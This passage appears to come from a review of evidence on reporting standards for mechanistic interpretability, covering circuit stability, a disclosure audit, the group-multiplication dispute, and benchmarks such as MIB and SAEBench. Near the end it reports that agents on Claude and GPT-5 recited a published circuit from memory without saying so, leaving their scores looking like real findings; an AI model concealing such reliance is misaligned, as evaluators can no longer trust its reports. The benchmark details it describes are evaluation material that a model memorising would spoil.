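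The variance study gives reason not to assume that the nearly disjoint circuits in GPT-2 Small reflect the same problem, even though they look like it. Instability would be expected if several explanations fit equally well, but it can also come from too few prompts or a poor approximation. A researcher would have to remove those two causes first to tell whether the problem is the same.

Whether a tie between circuits matters depends on the goal. Either circuit is enough to predict the output of the invented XOR network. But if someone reads that h₁ and h₂ are "the" circuit and removes them to stop the behaviour, the network will still answer correctly. A developer who tried to remove a dangerous capability this way could also leave it intact, with more serious consequences.

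### Which stability to report

These results support asking authors now for some account of uncertainty and, where they can build one, a null baseline. They don't support a particular numerical threshold, because the available measures conflict on the same circuits. The Llama agreement circuits were fairly stable, with stability indices of 0.66 and 0.69, but disagreed with the full model on at least three quarters of the prompts. The greater-than circuits were far less stable but far more faithful. Under the bootstrap, only one of the eight combinations in the table would meet the 0.8 threshold, and its circuit is a single edge. That edge also matched GPT-2 Small on 92% of the prompts, so a faithfulness test wouldn't have excluded it.

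Experts cannot yet say which measure of stability is right, and the answer may depend on how the result will be used. Someone who plans to edit one edge needs to know how often that edge recurs, but different edges are acceptable for predicting the model's behaviour if the predictions hold. Experts also cannot yet say which null baseline is right, and that may depend on the use too.

Researchers can put off choosing a measure if they keep the raw results. A hundred circuits of 20 edges each amount to 2,000 lines of text, and anyone who has them can later compute a Jaccard index, count how often each edge recurs, or apply a measure that nobody has proposed yet. Readers can't do any of this if authors publish only the mean.

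Requiring everyone to report the same summary number would be riskier, even without a pass mark, because authors would want theirs to look good. The results above suggest that they could raise a Jaccard index without learning anything more about the model, either by letting the software break ties in a fixed order or by shrinking the circuit until only its most dependable edge is left.

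## What published papers report, and how disputes were settled

Repeating an experiment shows how much its result can vary, but we need other evidence to learn what researchers usually disclose when they publish and what happens when two groups explain the same network differently. The evidence on disclosure comes mainly from one small audit. There are few disputes to study, but they are documented in enough detail for us to ask which rule, if any, would have helped.

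### An audit of ten papers, then thirty

Lin and Liu supported their disclosure norm with an audit of published work. One coder went through ten papers on circuits, sparse autoencoders, probing and causal abstraction, which matches a network's internals to a simpler causal model. Lin and Liu chose these papers deliberately, so the counts can't be used to estimate rates across the field. Two other people then separately coded 30 papers, using only the title, abstract, venue, year and type of method.

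| Question | Ten papers, one coder | Thirty papers, two coders | Raw agreement (thirty) | Kappa (thirty) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What does the abstract claim? | 8 implicitly causal, 2 openly causal without naming a basis | 18–22 implicitly causal | 0.80 | 0.56 |
| Does the main text state the assumptions? | 0 in a dedicated section, 6 partly, 4 not at all | 0 in a dedicated section | 0.57 | 0.26 |
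| Could a reported test falsify the claim? | 0 yes, 3 partly, 7 no | – | 0.77 | 0.52 |
| Does a validation metric stand in for the assumptions? | 5 yes, 3 partly, 2 no | 19–26 yes | 0.77 | 0.43 |

Kappa corrects for the agreement two coders would reach by chance. On the second question, the coders agreed on 57% of the papers, and the published figures imply that chance would have produced about 42% agreement. This gives a kappa of (0.57 − 0.42)/(1 − 0.42) = 0.26, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

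Lin and Liu warn that the exact counts depend on the coding rules. The last row gives a range of 19 to 26 because they resolved disagreements twice, once strictly and once permissively. When another person recoded the 30 papers, kappa against the strict labels was 0.25 on that question and 0.08 on the one about assumptions. Lin and Liu think the low agreement strengthens their case, because clear statements of assumptions would have been easy to code. But a vague rubric would produce the same disagreement, and so would asking coders about a paper's main text when they have seen only its abstract.

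That last problem undermines the most quotable result, that none of 30 papers had a dedicated section on assumptions. Abstracts rarely list a paper's sections, so coders who read only abstracts would have found almost none even if every paper had one. The evidence about main texts comes from the original ten papers. Even if those had been a random sample, finding no such section would be consistent with up to about 26% of all papers having one (0.74¹⁰ is about 0.05).

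Some of the single coder's labels are also open to dispute. The coder found no falsifiability test in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), the paper on the "John and Mary" circuit. Yet the paper sets out three criteria for validating a circuit and reports that its own circuit failed the most challenging tests. The coder could reply that these tests were aimed at the circuit rather than at the assumptions behind patching, but the rubric's wording doesn't make that distinction obvious. Lin and Liu also describe an early autoencoder study by Bricken and colleagues as work on GPT-2, when it used a one-layer transformer.

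### What a missing section proves

The ten-paper audit is decent evidence that authors didn't usually collect their assumptions in one place. It doesn't prove that they ignored those assumptions, since six of the ten papers discussed some of them elsewhere. It also doesn't show whether their conclusions were false, because a paper can be right or wrong about a circuit whether or not it mentions parallel pathways.

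The audit also cannot test whether disclosure reduces errors, because it found no papers with the section to compare with those without it. A conference could make the comparison possible by asking for the section one year and checking later how the papers fared.

Under the strict rule, all six autoencoder papers and all three causal abstraction papers gave validation metrics instead of stating their assumptions, but only two of the seven activation patching papers did. Lin and Liu attribute the lower rate to published work on how patching can mislead. The groups are small enough that the difference could be chance, but if Lin and Liu are right, researchers changed how they wrote because the problem was well known, without anyone enforcing a rule.

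### Two explanations of one small network

The best-documented dispute concerns networks that learn to combine shuffles. There are 120 ways to rearrange five cards, and doing one rearrangement after another always gives the same result as one of those 120. Mathematicians call this collection the group S₅. Researchers train a network with one hidden layer to take two rearrangements and output the combined one. The correct answer is known for all 14,400 possible pairs, which makes this about as easy a setting as interpretability offers.

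Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, claimed that the network multiplies matrices from a representation, which assigns a matrix to each element of a group so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix of the combined element. On a 12-hour clock, for example, each hour can be a rotation by 30 degrees. To add 3 and 4, the network would look up both rotations and multiply them to get 210 degrees. It would then score every possible answer *c* by undoing *c*'s rotation and taking the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of the rotation matrix that remains. Here the trace is twice the cosine of the remaining angle, so 7 scores 2 because no rotation remains, while 8 scores 1.73 and 1 scores −2. The procedure is the same for S₅, but the matrices are larger.

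The researchers had four kinds of evidence. Two representations, called "sign" and "standard", accounted for 84.8% of the variance in the logits and nearly all of the embeddings, the numbers by which the network encodes its inputs. The researchers could also recover the product matrices from the hidden layer. Removing the standard representation's product from that layer raised the loss, a measure of error, from about 0.000002 to 7.55, which is worse than random guessing, at 4.8. The fit was weaker in the neurons tied to the standard representation, where the product explained only 11.3% of the variance and another 12.1% remained unexplained. The researchers suggested that this remainder was a by-product of multiplying with a single layer, and showed that removing it did no harm.

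Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, rebuilt the same setup and reached a different conclusion. They found that almost every neuron takes nearly constant values on cosets, equal-sized blocks into which a group divides. For example, one block contains the 24 rearrangements that move the card in place 5 to place 1.

A neuron can test whether the combined rearrangement belongs to that block. The first rearrangement moves the card from place 5 to some place *k*, and the second moves the card in some place *m* to place 1. Together they move the card from place 5 to place 1 exactly when *k* equals *m*. The neuron adds −4, −2, 0, 2 or 4 for *k* = 1 to 5, and 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4 for *m* = 1 to 5, so the sum is zero only when they match. The hidden layer also turns negative sums into zero, so a partner neuron with the signs reversed has to detect those cases.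 One such test for each pairing of places is enough to identify the answer without any matrix multiplication.

Stander and colleagues argued that most of the earlier evidence fits both accounts. The two accounts predict the same logits apart from a constant, so no correlation with the logits could decide between them. The trace of a standard matrix is the number of cards that the rearrangement leaves in place, minus one. Under the matrix account, a candidate answer's score is therefore the number of places where it agrees with the correct answer, minus one. Under the other account, the score is the number of blocks the two answers share, which equals the number of places where they agree. Stander and colleagues couldn't find the lookup table or the matrix multiplication, except for the sign representation, where the matrices are just 1 and −1.

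### How a third group reconciled them

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found that both research teams had described single neurons correctly. Each rearrangement of the five cards has a standard matrix, which moves five evenly spaced vectors in four-dimensional space, one for each card, onto one another. A neuron that follows one of these vectors depends on the matrix, as Chughtai and colleagues said. It also takes the same value for every rearrangement that sends the vector to the same place, so it is constant on a coset.

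Neither earlier account properly explained how the neurons work together. In the new account, a complete circuit needs a neuron for every pair of vectors, so five vectors require 5 × 5 = 25 neurons. This also explains why networks learned the standard representation much more often than another one with matrices of the same size, as Chughtai and colleagues had reported. The smallest suitable set for that other representation has ten vectors, so its circuit needs 100 neurons.

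Wu and colleagues then tested the explanations by trying to turn each into a proof of the network's accuracy. They used the explanation to build an idealised network, then calculated the margin by which its correct answer beats the others and a limit on how far the real network's logits could differ from the ideal ones. If the margin is 5 and the limit is 3, the real network must be right on that input, but if the limit is 6, the proof doesn't show whether it is right. A good explanation should make it possible to prove high accuracy faster than by trying every input.

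For 100 networks trained on S₅, checking accuracy by trying every input took 2.20 seconds on average, while a proof based on the new explanation took 0.75. These proofs guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of the networks but gave no guarantee for roughly half. Proofs based on the coset explanation gave no guarantee for any network. Wu and colleagues caution that a failed proof may only mean that their mathematical version of an informal idea was too pessimistic. They claim to understand about half the networks, although the neurons in all 100 have the properties that both earlier groups described.

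Other researchers have accepted the reconciliation. *Sequential Group Composition* (2026) credits Wu and colleagues with unifying the two formalisms. Theorists are still working on why training produces these structures, for example in *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026).

### Whether a rule would have helped sooner

*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* opens with this dispute and says that methodological differences had made the two results incomparable. This seems wrong, because Stander and colleagues used the same task and architecture and compared the two accounts point by point. Both groups also published their code, so a disclosure rule would have added little. The conflict became public about ten months after the first paper because somebody repeated the work.

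A required null baseline would have added more. Stander and colleagues became confident in their coset explanation only after a series of interventions, such as swapping the network's two embeddings or reversing the sign of one. Wu and colleagues repeated these interventions on networks trained to add numbers modulo 53. Because 53 is prime, the group of numbers under this addition has no subgroups that give useful cosets, so the coset explanation can't be true there.

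| Intervention | Accuracy on S₅ | Accuracy on addition modulo 53 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 99.55% |
| Swap the two embeddings | 1% | 3.85% |
| Reverse the sign of one | 0% | 0% |
| Reverse the sign of both | 100% | 99.69% |
| Add noise with mean 1 | 88% | 49.80% |
| Add noise with mean −1 | 98% | 83.17% |

Every intervention changed the results in the same direction in both cases. The interventions could have refuted the coset account, but the fact that it passed was weak evidence for it. A result that Stander and colleagues had counted against the matrix account was also weak evidence. When they replaced the hidden layer's function max(0, *x*) with the absolute value |*x*|, the loss fell. But max(0, *x*) equals (*x* + |*x*|)/2, and the *x*/2 parts cancel in Wu and colleagues' circuit, so the change roughly doubles a signal that was already correct. The loss also fell in the networks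 that add modulo 53.

Training one more kind of small network takes very little work, and a reviewer could have asked for it in 2023. The result would have shown that the interventions didn't single out cosets, but it wouldn't have revealed the sets of vectors. Finding those required a closer look at the weights and a new idea, which took until October 2024. Wu and colleagues credit a demanding test with part of their progress, because failed proofs showed them which networks they hadn't understood. But such proofs couldn't be a minimum requirement for work on large language models, because researchers can't yet produce them for those models.

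The dispute therefore supports a rule about controls, but it is not evidence that a standard would have supplied the right explanation. A rule that made authors choose between "matrix" and "coset" as official categories would have made that explanation harder to find.

### The "John and Mary" circuit after publication

Researchers have checked the circuit for the "John and Mary" sentences several times since it was published, which is unusual. The informal retest by causal scrubbing seems the most damaging, because it recovered only fractions of the original logit difference. In causal scrubbing, researchers write down what information each part is supposed to carry, then replace its value with one from another prompt that carries the same information. They give parts outside the hypothesis values from unrelated prompts. If the hypothesis is complete, the model should still do the task.

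For example, four of the circuit's heads seem mainly to signal whether the repeated name came first or second in the opening clause. If so, a head's output on "When Mary and John went to the store, John" should be replaceable by its output on a sentence with other names in the same order. This test is much stricter than the usual faithfulness test, which keeps the circuit's own values. A low score could mean that the circuit lacks some heads, that the researchers described a head's job too simply, or that the mixture of values disturbed the model. It doesn't necessarily mean that the original heads are the wrong ones. The original paper had already reported that its circuit failed the hardest tests, so the retest qualifies the claim more than it overturns it.

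*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023), by Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues, is Lin and Liu's preferred example of a correction. It examines patching a single direction within an activation instead of the whole value. Suppose an activation has two parts, (*u*, *v*). The first tracks the order of the names, but nothing later in the network reads it. The second controls the output but is always 0. Patching a prompt with (−1, 0) using one with (1, 0), but only along the diagonal direction where *u* and *v* change together, gives (0, 1). The output changes as predicted because the patch has switched on a part that the model wasn't using.

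Copying the whole activation would have given (1, 0) and had no effect. The original circuit study patched whole heads, so this illusion doesn't directly refute it. But it justifies asking researchers who patch directions to compare their result with a patch of the full component, which is a specific test and easy to run.

*Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) returns to the task in GPT-2 Small and in five models retrained with the same recipe and different random seeds. Interventions were made only at the last word. In GPT-2 Small, no single head scored above 0.073 on the paper's measure and no pair scored above 0.466. The smallest set that reaches 0.9 has three heads, and the smallest that reaches 0.95 has four among the candidates searched. In the retrained models, two or three heads reach 0.95. These counts don't contradict the original circuit, which had seven kinds of heads, because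 that circuit covered the whole sentence. A circuit's size therefore means little unless the intervention and the cut-off are reported with it.

### Who repeats whose work

People did these checks because they happened to be interested. Second Look Research is more organised and aims to publish open-source replications of interpretability and other AI safety research in one place. There seems to be no published count for 2025 or 2026 of how many mechanistic findings other groups have tried to replicate, or how many of those attempts succeeded. Some of the information exists only in conversation. For example, Samuel Marks remarked in a social media discussion that the experiment of training autoencoders on random networks had been done at least three times.

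*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* argues that researchers have little incentive to check small parts of other people's papers, because the work takes time and brings little prestige. It suggests public profiles that would credit researchers for reviews, negative results and partial replications. Nobody has yet shown that such credit would be enough of an incentive.

A simple count of successful replications would also hide a lot. Stander and colleagues trained the same kind of network as Chughtai and colleagues and confirmed that its weights concentrate on a few representations, but they did not find the matrix multiplication that Chughtai and colleagues had described. Wu and colleagues later agreed with parts of both accounts. It is unclear whether this should count as a successful replication, so a useful register would record separately whether the measurement was reproduced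 and whether the explanation held up.

A further problem with replication by AI agents is that they may recall a famous result from training instead of rediscovering it. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reproduces a response in which GPT-5 described the "John and Mary" circuit from memory, listed particular heads, and wrongly attributed the work to Anthropic. The retrained models are a better test because their important heads needn't be in the same places.

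### Four families of method, judged on three criteria

*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares families of methods by whether each makes claims that a test could prove wrong (falsifiability), finds the same mechanism across runs and small changes (reproducibility), and predicts failures on new inputs (predictivity).

| Family | Falsifiable | Reproducible | Predictive |
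|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders | Maybe | No | Maybe |
| Concept bottleneck models | Yes | Maybe | No |
| Attention maps | No | No | No |
| Probing | Maybe | Yes | Maybe |

Concept bottleneck models first predict concepts that experts have labelled, such as signs of arthritis in an X-ray, then use those predictions to produce an answer. Attention maps show which words a model's attention heads weight most.

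The table reflects the judgement of Lee and colleagues, who give no scoring procedure or measure of agreement between raters and discuss some families in far more detail than others. Autoencoders get a "no" for reproducibility partly because their features change with the training data, but the experiments with different seeds showed that consistency between runs also depends on the autoencoder's design. Probing gets a "yes", although a probe can give the same impressive result every time on a network with random weights. Fazl Barez, a co-author, also helped write two of the proposals for standards, so the table isn't an independent verdict on whether the field needs them.

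Their worked example is more useful than the ratings. A model translates "The doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish and makes the doctor male. Researchers find a neuron that drives the masculine word. In the toy training data every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor, so the neuron could stand for "doctor", which would suggest bias, or simply for "male". Repeating the analysis on similar sentences would support both readings, which differ only on new kinds of sentences, such as one about a man who isn't a doctor. Similarly, a rule that required only reproducibility would have accepted both the matrix and coset accounts, because every network that Wu and colleagues trained had the properties each account relied on.

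## Benchmarks the field already shares, and what happened to them

A benchmark fixes the models, the tasks and the score, often before anyone knows which score is right. Most minimal practices would fix much less, so the benchmarks that interpretability researchers already share are a fairly hard test of early standardisation.

### Networks whose circuits somebody built

The cleanest test of a circuit-finding method is a network whose circuit is already known. Tracr builds such networks from programs, but their weights are ones that training would rarely produce. InterpBench, from 2024, has 86 "semi-synthetic" transformers that are closer to real models. People choose the circuit, then train the network to implement it. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* includes both among its sample standards and would require a method to recover a known mechanism before anyone applies it to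 an opaque model.

In *MIB*, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) point out that these tasks are rather simple because people have to design the circuits by hand. They trained another such network, with a built-in circuit for the "John and Mary" sentences, and had each method score every edge. A method's result is the probability that it scores an edge in the circuit above one outside it, so 0.5 is chance.

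The best method scored 0.81. Exact patching, which the faster methods only approximate, scored 0.28, worse than chance. Mueller and colleagues suggest that it may have done badly because it is slow and so was run on fewer examples. It also tests edges one at a time, and removing several together can have a different effect. Random scores got 0.44 instead of 0.5, so small differences on this test probably mean little.

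### Scoring circuits without an answer key

The rest of the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, or MIB, uses ordinary models, whose true circuits nobody knows. Its four main tasks are the "John and Mary" sentences, two-digit arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and school science questions. The models range from GPT-2 Small to a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. The organisers fix the alternative prompt that supplies the patched values, and they keep a private test set, which for the "John and Mary" task contains names that are not in the public data.

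MIB measures a circuit's faithfulness as

f = (circuit − empty) / (full model − empty),

where each term is a logit difference and "empty" is the model with every component patched. A method has to supply circuits of many sizes, from 0.1% of the edges upwards, which gives a curve of f against size. The area under the curve is called CPR, and higher is better. The area between the curve and the line f = 1 is called CMD, and lower is better.

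CPR and CMD can rank methods differently. Suppose one method's curve rises in a straight line from 0 to 1 as the circuit grows to 20% of the edges, then stays there. Its CPR is 0.90 and its CMD is 0.10. Another method first adds the edges that favour the right answer, so its curve rises to 1.5 at 20%, then falls steadily back to 1 as it adds the opposing edges. Its CPR is better, at 1.15, but its CMD is worse, at 0.28. Mueller and colleagues split faithfulness into these two measures because researchers had been using the one word both for finding the parts that help a model and for finding all the parts that matter.

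This table sets the known-circuit test beside CMD on the same task in two ordinary models.

| Method | Known circuit (higher is better) | CMD, GPT-2 Small | CMD, Qwen-2.5 0.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Exact patching | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| Attribution patching, average values | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.18 |
| Attribution patching, alternative prompt | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
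| The same, slopes averaged between the inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| The same, slopes averaged between the activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 |

The method that averages slopes between the inputs gave the best results overall on MIB's two measures. On the known circuit, it did worse than the crude method of patching in average values, even though the crude method did badly on both ordinary models. One artificial network isn't enough to show which ranking is right, but the disagreement is a good reason not to equate doing well on either test with "finding the circuit".

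Some of the ranking in MIB follows from its scoring rules. Methods that patch in values from the alternative prompt do best, which Mueller and colleagues expected because MIB scores circuits with the same kind of patch. Methods that select whole components do poorly, probably because MIB counts all of a component's outgoing edges toward the circuit's size.

The areas also give most of the weight to circuits too large for anyone to publish. Circuits with more than half of the edges account for half of the score, and those with less than 1% account for a hundredth. In GPT-2 Small, 1% is about 325 edges. The two rival "John and Mary" circuits described earlier, with 5 and 20 edges, are smaller than the smallest size that MIB tests. A method could therefore have a nearly perfect CMD without showing which 20 edges matter most.

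### Looking for a variable

MIB's other track tests whether a method can find where a model stores a particular quantity. A researcher writes down a simple algorithm the model might follow, picks one of its variables, and names the features that are supposed to hold it. The benchmark then swaps those features between two prompts and compares the model's answer with the algorithm's.

Adding 17 and 25 carries a 1, while adding 30 and 47 carries nothing. If we copy the "carry" variable from the second sum into the first, the algorithm outputs 32 instead of 42. If the researcher has found the features that represent the carry in the model, copying them in the same way should make the model output 32 too.

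The leading baseline was distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns directions in the activations using the algorithm's variable as its target. The other methods learned which ready-made features to select. On the colour questions in Gemma 2 2B, the swap for the position of the right answer worked 77% of the time with DAS, averaged over layers, compared with 63% for single neurons, 51% for sparse autoencoder features, and 44% for swapping the whole activation. The pattern was similar elsewhere, though autoencoder features and neurons often scored about the same on facts about cities.

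No method did well at finding the variable for the carried 1. Results were at chance on Gemma and only slightly encouraging on Llama. Mueller and colleagues say that the models may have no such variable, or may store it in a form that these methods cannot find. Because the benchmark scores methods against the researcher's guess at the model's algorithm, a low score could mean that either the method or the guess is wrong.

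### Four teams

In 2025 the BlackboxNLP workshop ran a competition on MIB. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports ten methods from four teams, a small turnout for a benchmark meant to organise the field. Only one team entered the variable track. Yaniv Nikankin, who led one of the three circuit teams, had also helped to write MIB.

The best CPR scores in the November 2025 results came from a team led by Philipp Mondorf, which averaged the edge scores of four existing methods. On the "John and Mary" task in GPT-2 Small, the team scored 2.43, compared with 1.85 for the strongest baseline overall and 2.30 for exact patching. But it entered only three of the eleven combinations of task and model. A CPR of 2.43 also means that the circuits preferred the right name far more strongly than GPT-2 Small does, which is an odd thing to reward in an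 explanation of that model.

The same method has a CMD of 0.03 on this task. CMD is the area between the curve and 1, so for a single series of circuits it must be at least as large as the gap between CPR and 1, which is 1.43 here. The method must therefore have returned different circuits for the two measures. If a paper reported either score without its circuits, readers wouldn't know which explanation the score supported.

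Nikankin's team had the best CMD scores (lower is better). It resampled the training prompts and dropped every edge whose effect changed sign between samples, which made the bootstrap, proposed by others as a check on circuits, part of the search. The entry did about as well as the best baselines on most tasks, but it scored 0.45 on the colour questions in Llama, where plain attribution patching scored 0.09. A third team's method scored 0.02 in GPT-2 Small but 0.57 in Qwen, which is close to random. Arad and colleagues describe all the entries as better than or comparable to the strongest baselines, but these figures don't support that. The "John and Mary" task left little room for improvement because the baselines already had CMDs of 0.01 to 0.04.

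In the variable track, the winning team made large gains with low-dimensional and non-linear projections of the activations. These gains deserve some suspicion, because a flexible non-linear map may compute the variable itself instead of finding it in the model. Denis Sutter and colleagues argued in 2025 that matching a model to an algorithm can become too permissive to be informative, mainly when such maps are allowed. A private test set can reveal that a map has memorised the training prompts, but not that it has learned to do the task itself.

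In 2026, *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* recommended MIB for comparing methods, and Barez and colleagues listed it among the field's tests of causal validity. Such recommendations show that researchers know the benchmark, but not whether they run it.

### The rise and decline of sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders are the best test of the claim that methods change too fast for standards, because they went from a novelty to a method of doubtful value in about two years. In 2023, two research groups reported that sparse autoencoder features in small models were easier to interpret than single neurons. By mid-2024, researchers had extracted features from models with billions of parameters. That year, researchers also introduced at least four new designs (Gated, JumpReLU, Top-k and Batch Top-k) and released free collections of trained autoencoders for Gemma and Llama.

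The designers of these variants mostly competed on how well an autoencoder reconstructs the activations at a given level of sparsity. Shared benchmarks released in 2025 went beyond reconstruction. SAEBench, by Karvonen and colleagues, tests only autoencoders but includes practical tasks, such as removing gender bias from a classifier. Autoencoders with better reconstruction did not reliably do better on these tasks, and the ranking of designs changed with the metric. AxBench scores methods by how well they steer a model towards a given concept, and autoencoders did poorly compared with simple baselines. MIB's comparison with neurons appeared the same year. Google DeepMind had reached a similar conclusion from its own practical tasks and moved on to other work, as described earlier.

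MIB and AxBench may have been a little unfair to autoencoders, because they supply the concept in advance, while autoencoders are meant for finding concepts that nobody thought to look for. A fair test of discovery is much harder to build. Barez and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction. They recommend supervised methods such as DAS and probes for known concepts, and reserve autoencoders for exploration. They also advise researchers to call the features one approximate decomposition among several.

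Researchers now also use newer methods. A transcoder learns sparse features that predict a feed-forward network's output from its input, so it describes what the layer does, not only what passes through it. In a cross-layer transcoder, a feature found at one layer can contribute to the outputs of many later layers. Crosscoders learn features shared by several layers or by two models. Other methods train a language model to describe activations in words.

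The last family has already had disappointing results in comparisons too. In one study from 2026, agents with tools that read activations predicted a model's behaviour no better than agents that had only transcripts. In another, a system with no access to the model's internals could solve the standard benchmarks for such descriptions. The earlier trouble with probes and autoencoders had shown why that control was needed.

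### How a score improves while the features get worse

An autoencoder's training offers a small, well-documented case of a measure failing under pressure. We would like few features to be active at once, but the number of active features gives gradient descent no useful slope to follow. The original design therefore penalises the sum of their strengths:

loss = reconstruction error + λ × (sum of the feature strengths),

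where λ sets how much sparsity matters. Now suppose that a feature has strength 4 and its direction has length 1. Cut the strength to 0.4 and stretch the direction to length 10, and the reconstruction stays the same while the penalty falls by nine tenths. The same number of features is active. Designers closed this loophole by fixing the length of the directions.

The penalty still made every active feature come out too weak, an effect called shrinkage. If a feature's correct strength is 4 and the penalty's weight λ is 1, the autoencoder minimises (4 − z)² + z, which gives z = 3.5. The Gated, JumpReLU and Top-k designs exist largely to remove this effect.

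Counting the active features directly still leaves a problem, which David Chanin and colleagues call feature absorption. For example, an autoencoder might have one feature for "starts with S" and another for the word "short". Both should be active when the model reads "short", but the autoencoder can fold the "starts with S" direction into the "short" feature and leave the general feature off. This takes one active feature instead of two, with no loss in reconstruction, so the usual scores improve. But a researcher who relies on the "starts with S" feature then has a detector that silently misses "short" and any other word absorbed in the same way.

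Absorption would matter a good deal if the affected feature stood for "deceptive" rather than "starts with S". Researchers can detect it by training a probe for the same concept and looking for inputs where the probe responds and the feature doesn't. Absorption is also a reason for caution about pass marks, because one that required fewer active features at the same reconstruction error would have favoured the autoencoders that absorbed more.

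All of this could happen with honest researchers, who published the same numbers as everybody else because those numbers were easy to compute. Barez and colleagues add that few comparisons of designs have checked whether results differ more between designs than between random seeds, so some of the reported progress may have been noise.

### Which rules outlived the method

If a conference had written a standard for autoencoders in 2024, parts of it would now be useless, but others would have applied to the newer methods with little change.

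| Possible rule from 2024 | Transcoders and crosscoders | Models that describe activations in words |
|---|---|---|
| Beat the original autoencoder design | Says little | Doesn't apply |
| Report the number of active features | Applies, unless the design fixes it | Doesn't apply |
| Report how many features are never active | Applies | Doesn't apply |
| Report reconstruction error | Applies, with a different target | Applies only if the words are turned back into activations |
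| Repeat the training with other seeds | Applies | Applies |
| Intervene to test what the explanation claims | Applies | Applies |
| Compare with a simple method or one that cannot see the internals | Applies | Applies |

The first rule became outdated before the method did. Once shrinkage was widely known, a new design could beat the original partly because it didn't shrink its features. In the Top-k design, the researcher chooses the number of active features beforehand, so that number is no longer a result. The rules that lasted are about the evidence for a claim.

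A rule can also still apply to new methods but no longer test them. Researchers use cross-layer transcoders to trace a model's computation on a single prompt. They replace the feed-forward networks with the transcoders' features, copy the attention patterns from the original run, and add a correction at each layer for whatever the features fail to reconstruct. These corrections guarantee that the result matches the original model exactly, so every such study would pass a rule that an explanation must reproduce the model's output. When Anthropic's researchers relied on the transcoders' reconstructions alone in an 18-layer model, its top prediction agreed with the original's on only about half of the prompts. A standard for circuits written in 2023 would not have required this second test.

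### Do patching, steering and circuit discovery endure?

Of the three approaches that *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* expects to last, activation patching has the best record. Researchers were patching language models by 2020, MIB built both of its tracks on the technique in 2025, and in 2026 a team gave it to an automated interpretability agent as one of its tools. Zhang and Nanda's 2023 advice on patching also held up, without anyone having to enforce it. MIB patches in values from a similar prompt and measures the logit difference, as they recommended, and cites their evidence for using the logit difference.

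The goal of circuit discovery has lasted longer than its techniques. In 2022 researchers searched by hand for attention heads. They later automated the search and replaced exact patching with gradient approximations in models too large for it. The parts of a circuit may now be heads, single neurons or transcoder features. A guideline to test whether the chosen parts are necessary would still apply after these changes, but one about how to count edges would not. Steering is only partly stable. The test is still whether the output changes as intended, but researchers keep changing how they find a direction.

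So the objection that the field is changing too fast for shared standards is correct about designs and their numbers, but mostly wrong about controls and interventions, at least over the six years for which there is evidence.

### Published circuits as the answer key

*Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* built a benchmark from the field's own findings and then examined what went wrong. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.1 received a circuit that human researchers had already located, and had to work out what each part does. It could patch activations, inspect attention, read off intermediate predictions and invent new prompts. GPT-5 then compared the agent's descriptions with those in six published analyses. The circuits ranged from eight attention heads for completing acronyms to 64 for tracking which object is in which box.

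The agent's answers came fairly close to the human descriptions. It made 6,382 tool calls, about 14 for each part. But a simpler system that was given a fixed set of results once and ran no experiments scored about as well. The scoring compared final answers, so the agent got no credit for testing its ideas.

Some of the published answers were doubtful. An earlier study had labelled one head in Pythia-160M a "previous-token head", meaning that it attends to the token just before the current one. On 150 ordinary passages, it attended most to the previous token in only 42% of cases. An agent that reported this would lose marks for disagreeing with the published answer. Several heads in the box-tracking circuit also did not consistently behave as their label suggested.

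The other problem was that Claude, like GPT-5, could recite the "John and Mary" circuit from memory, without running any experiments. It never mentioned during the task that it recognised the circuit, and its answers were imperfect, so nobody would have guessed from its scores that it already knew the answer. To test whether it used the evidence, the researchers mixed scrambled results into the real ones. Its performance fell sharply only when more than 70% of the mixture was scrambled. Either it relied on memory when the noise was moderate, or it could still detect the real pattern.

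They also tried a score that needs no published answer. Heads in a well-formed group should do the same job, so swapping their weights should hardly change the model's output. The score runs from −1 to 1. For the "John and Mary" circuit, the human grouping scored 0.21, the agent averaged 0.03 and random groups −0.28. For acronyms, the agent's best run scored 0.30, compared with 0.16 for the human grouping. In a circuit for naming the colours of objects, the human grouping scored only 0.02, which suggests either that the grouping is poor or that the score misses whatever those heads have in common.

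If a standard had adopted these six analyses as its reference in 2024, it would have rewarded methods for repeating their mistakes. MIB mostly avoids this because its circuit track scores a circuit on what it does under intervention, not on whether it contains the well-known heads, so an unexpected circuit can still win. The exception is the baseline for the "John and Mary" variables, which searches only the four heads that the original paper identified, though later entrants may propose others.

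### Standards that come with the software

Researchers also follow conventions that no one proposed as standards. The agent's tools ran on TransformerLens, an open-source library that Neel Nanda and Joseph Bloom released in 2022. One tool ignored the first position in every text, where attention heads often place surplus attention, and rescaled the rest to total 100%. This is sensible, but it changes what the user sees. If a head put 80% of its attention on the first position, 12% on the previous token and 8% elsewhere, the tool would report 60% on the previous token, making the head look much more like a previous-token head than it is.

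Settings also spread from paper to paper. MIB's attribution methods average slopes over five steps because an earlier paper used five. Few groups can afford to train their own autoencoders, so MIB bases its conclusions about them on the public collections for Gemma and Llama, which differ in design. The settings used for those collections partly determined the findings of a large share of later studies.

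This is evidence that defaults spread, but much weaker evidence of how often they change a conclusion. Nobody seems to have counted the studies that keep the defaults. Different settings produced two nearly disjoint circuits in GPT-2 Small, which gives some idea of the risk. If a library had shipped with either setting as its default, most of its users would probably have agreed with one another, and their agreement would have looked like replication. Requiring authors to disclose their settings, including those left at their defaults, would add a few lines to each paper, and the library could print them.

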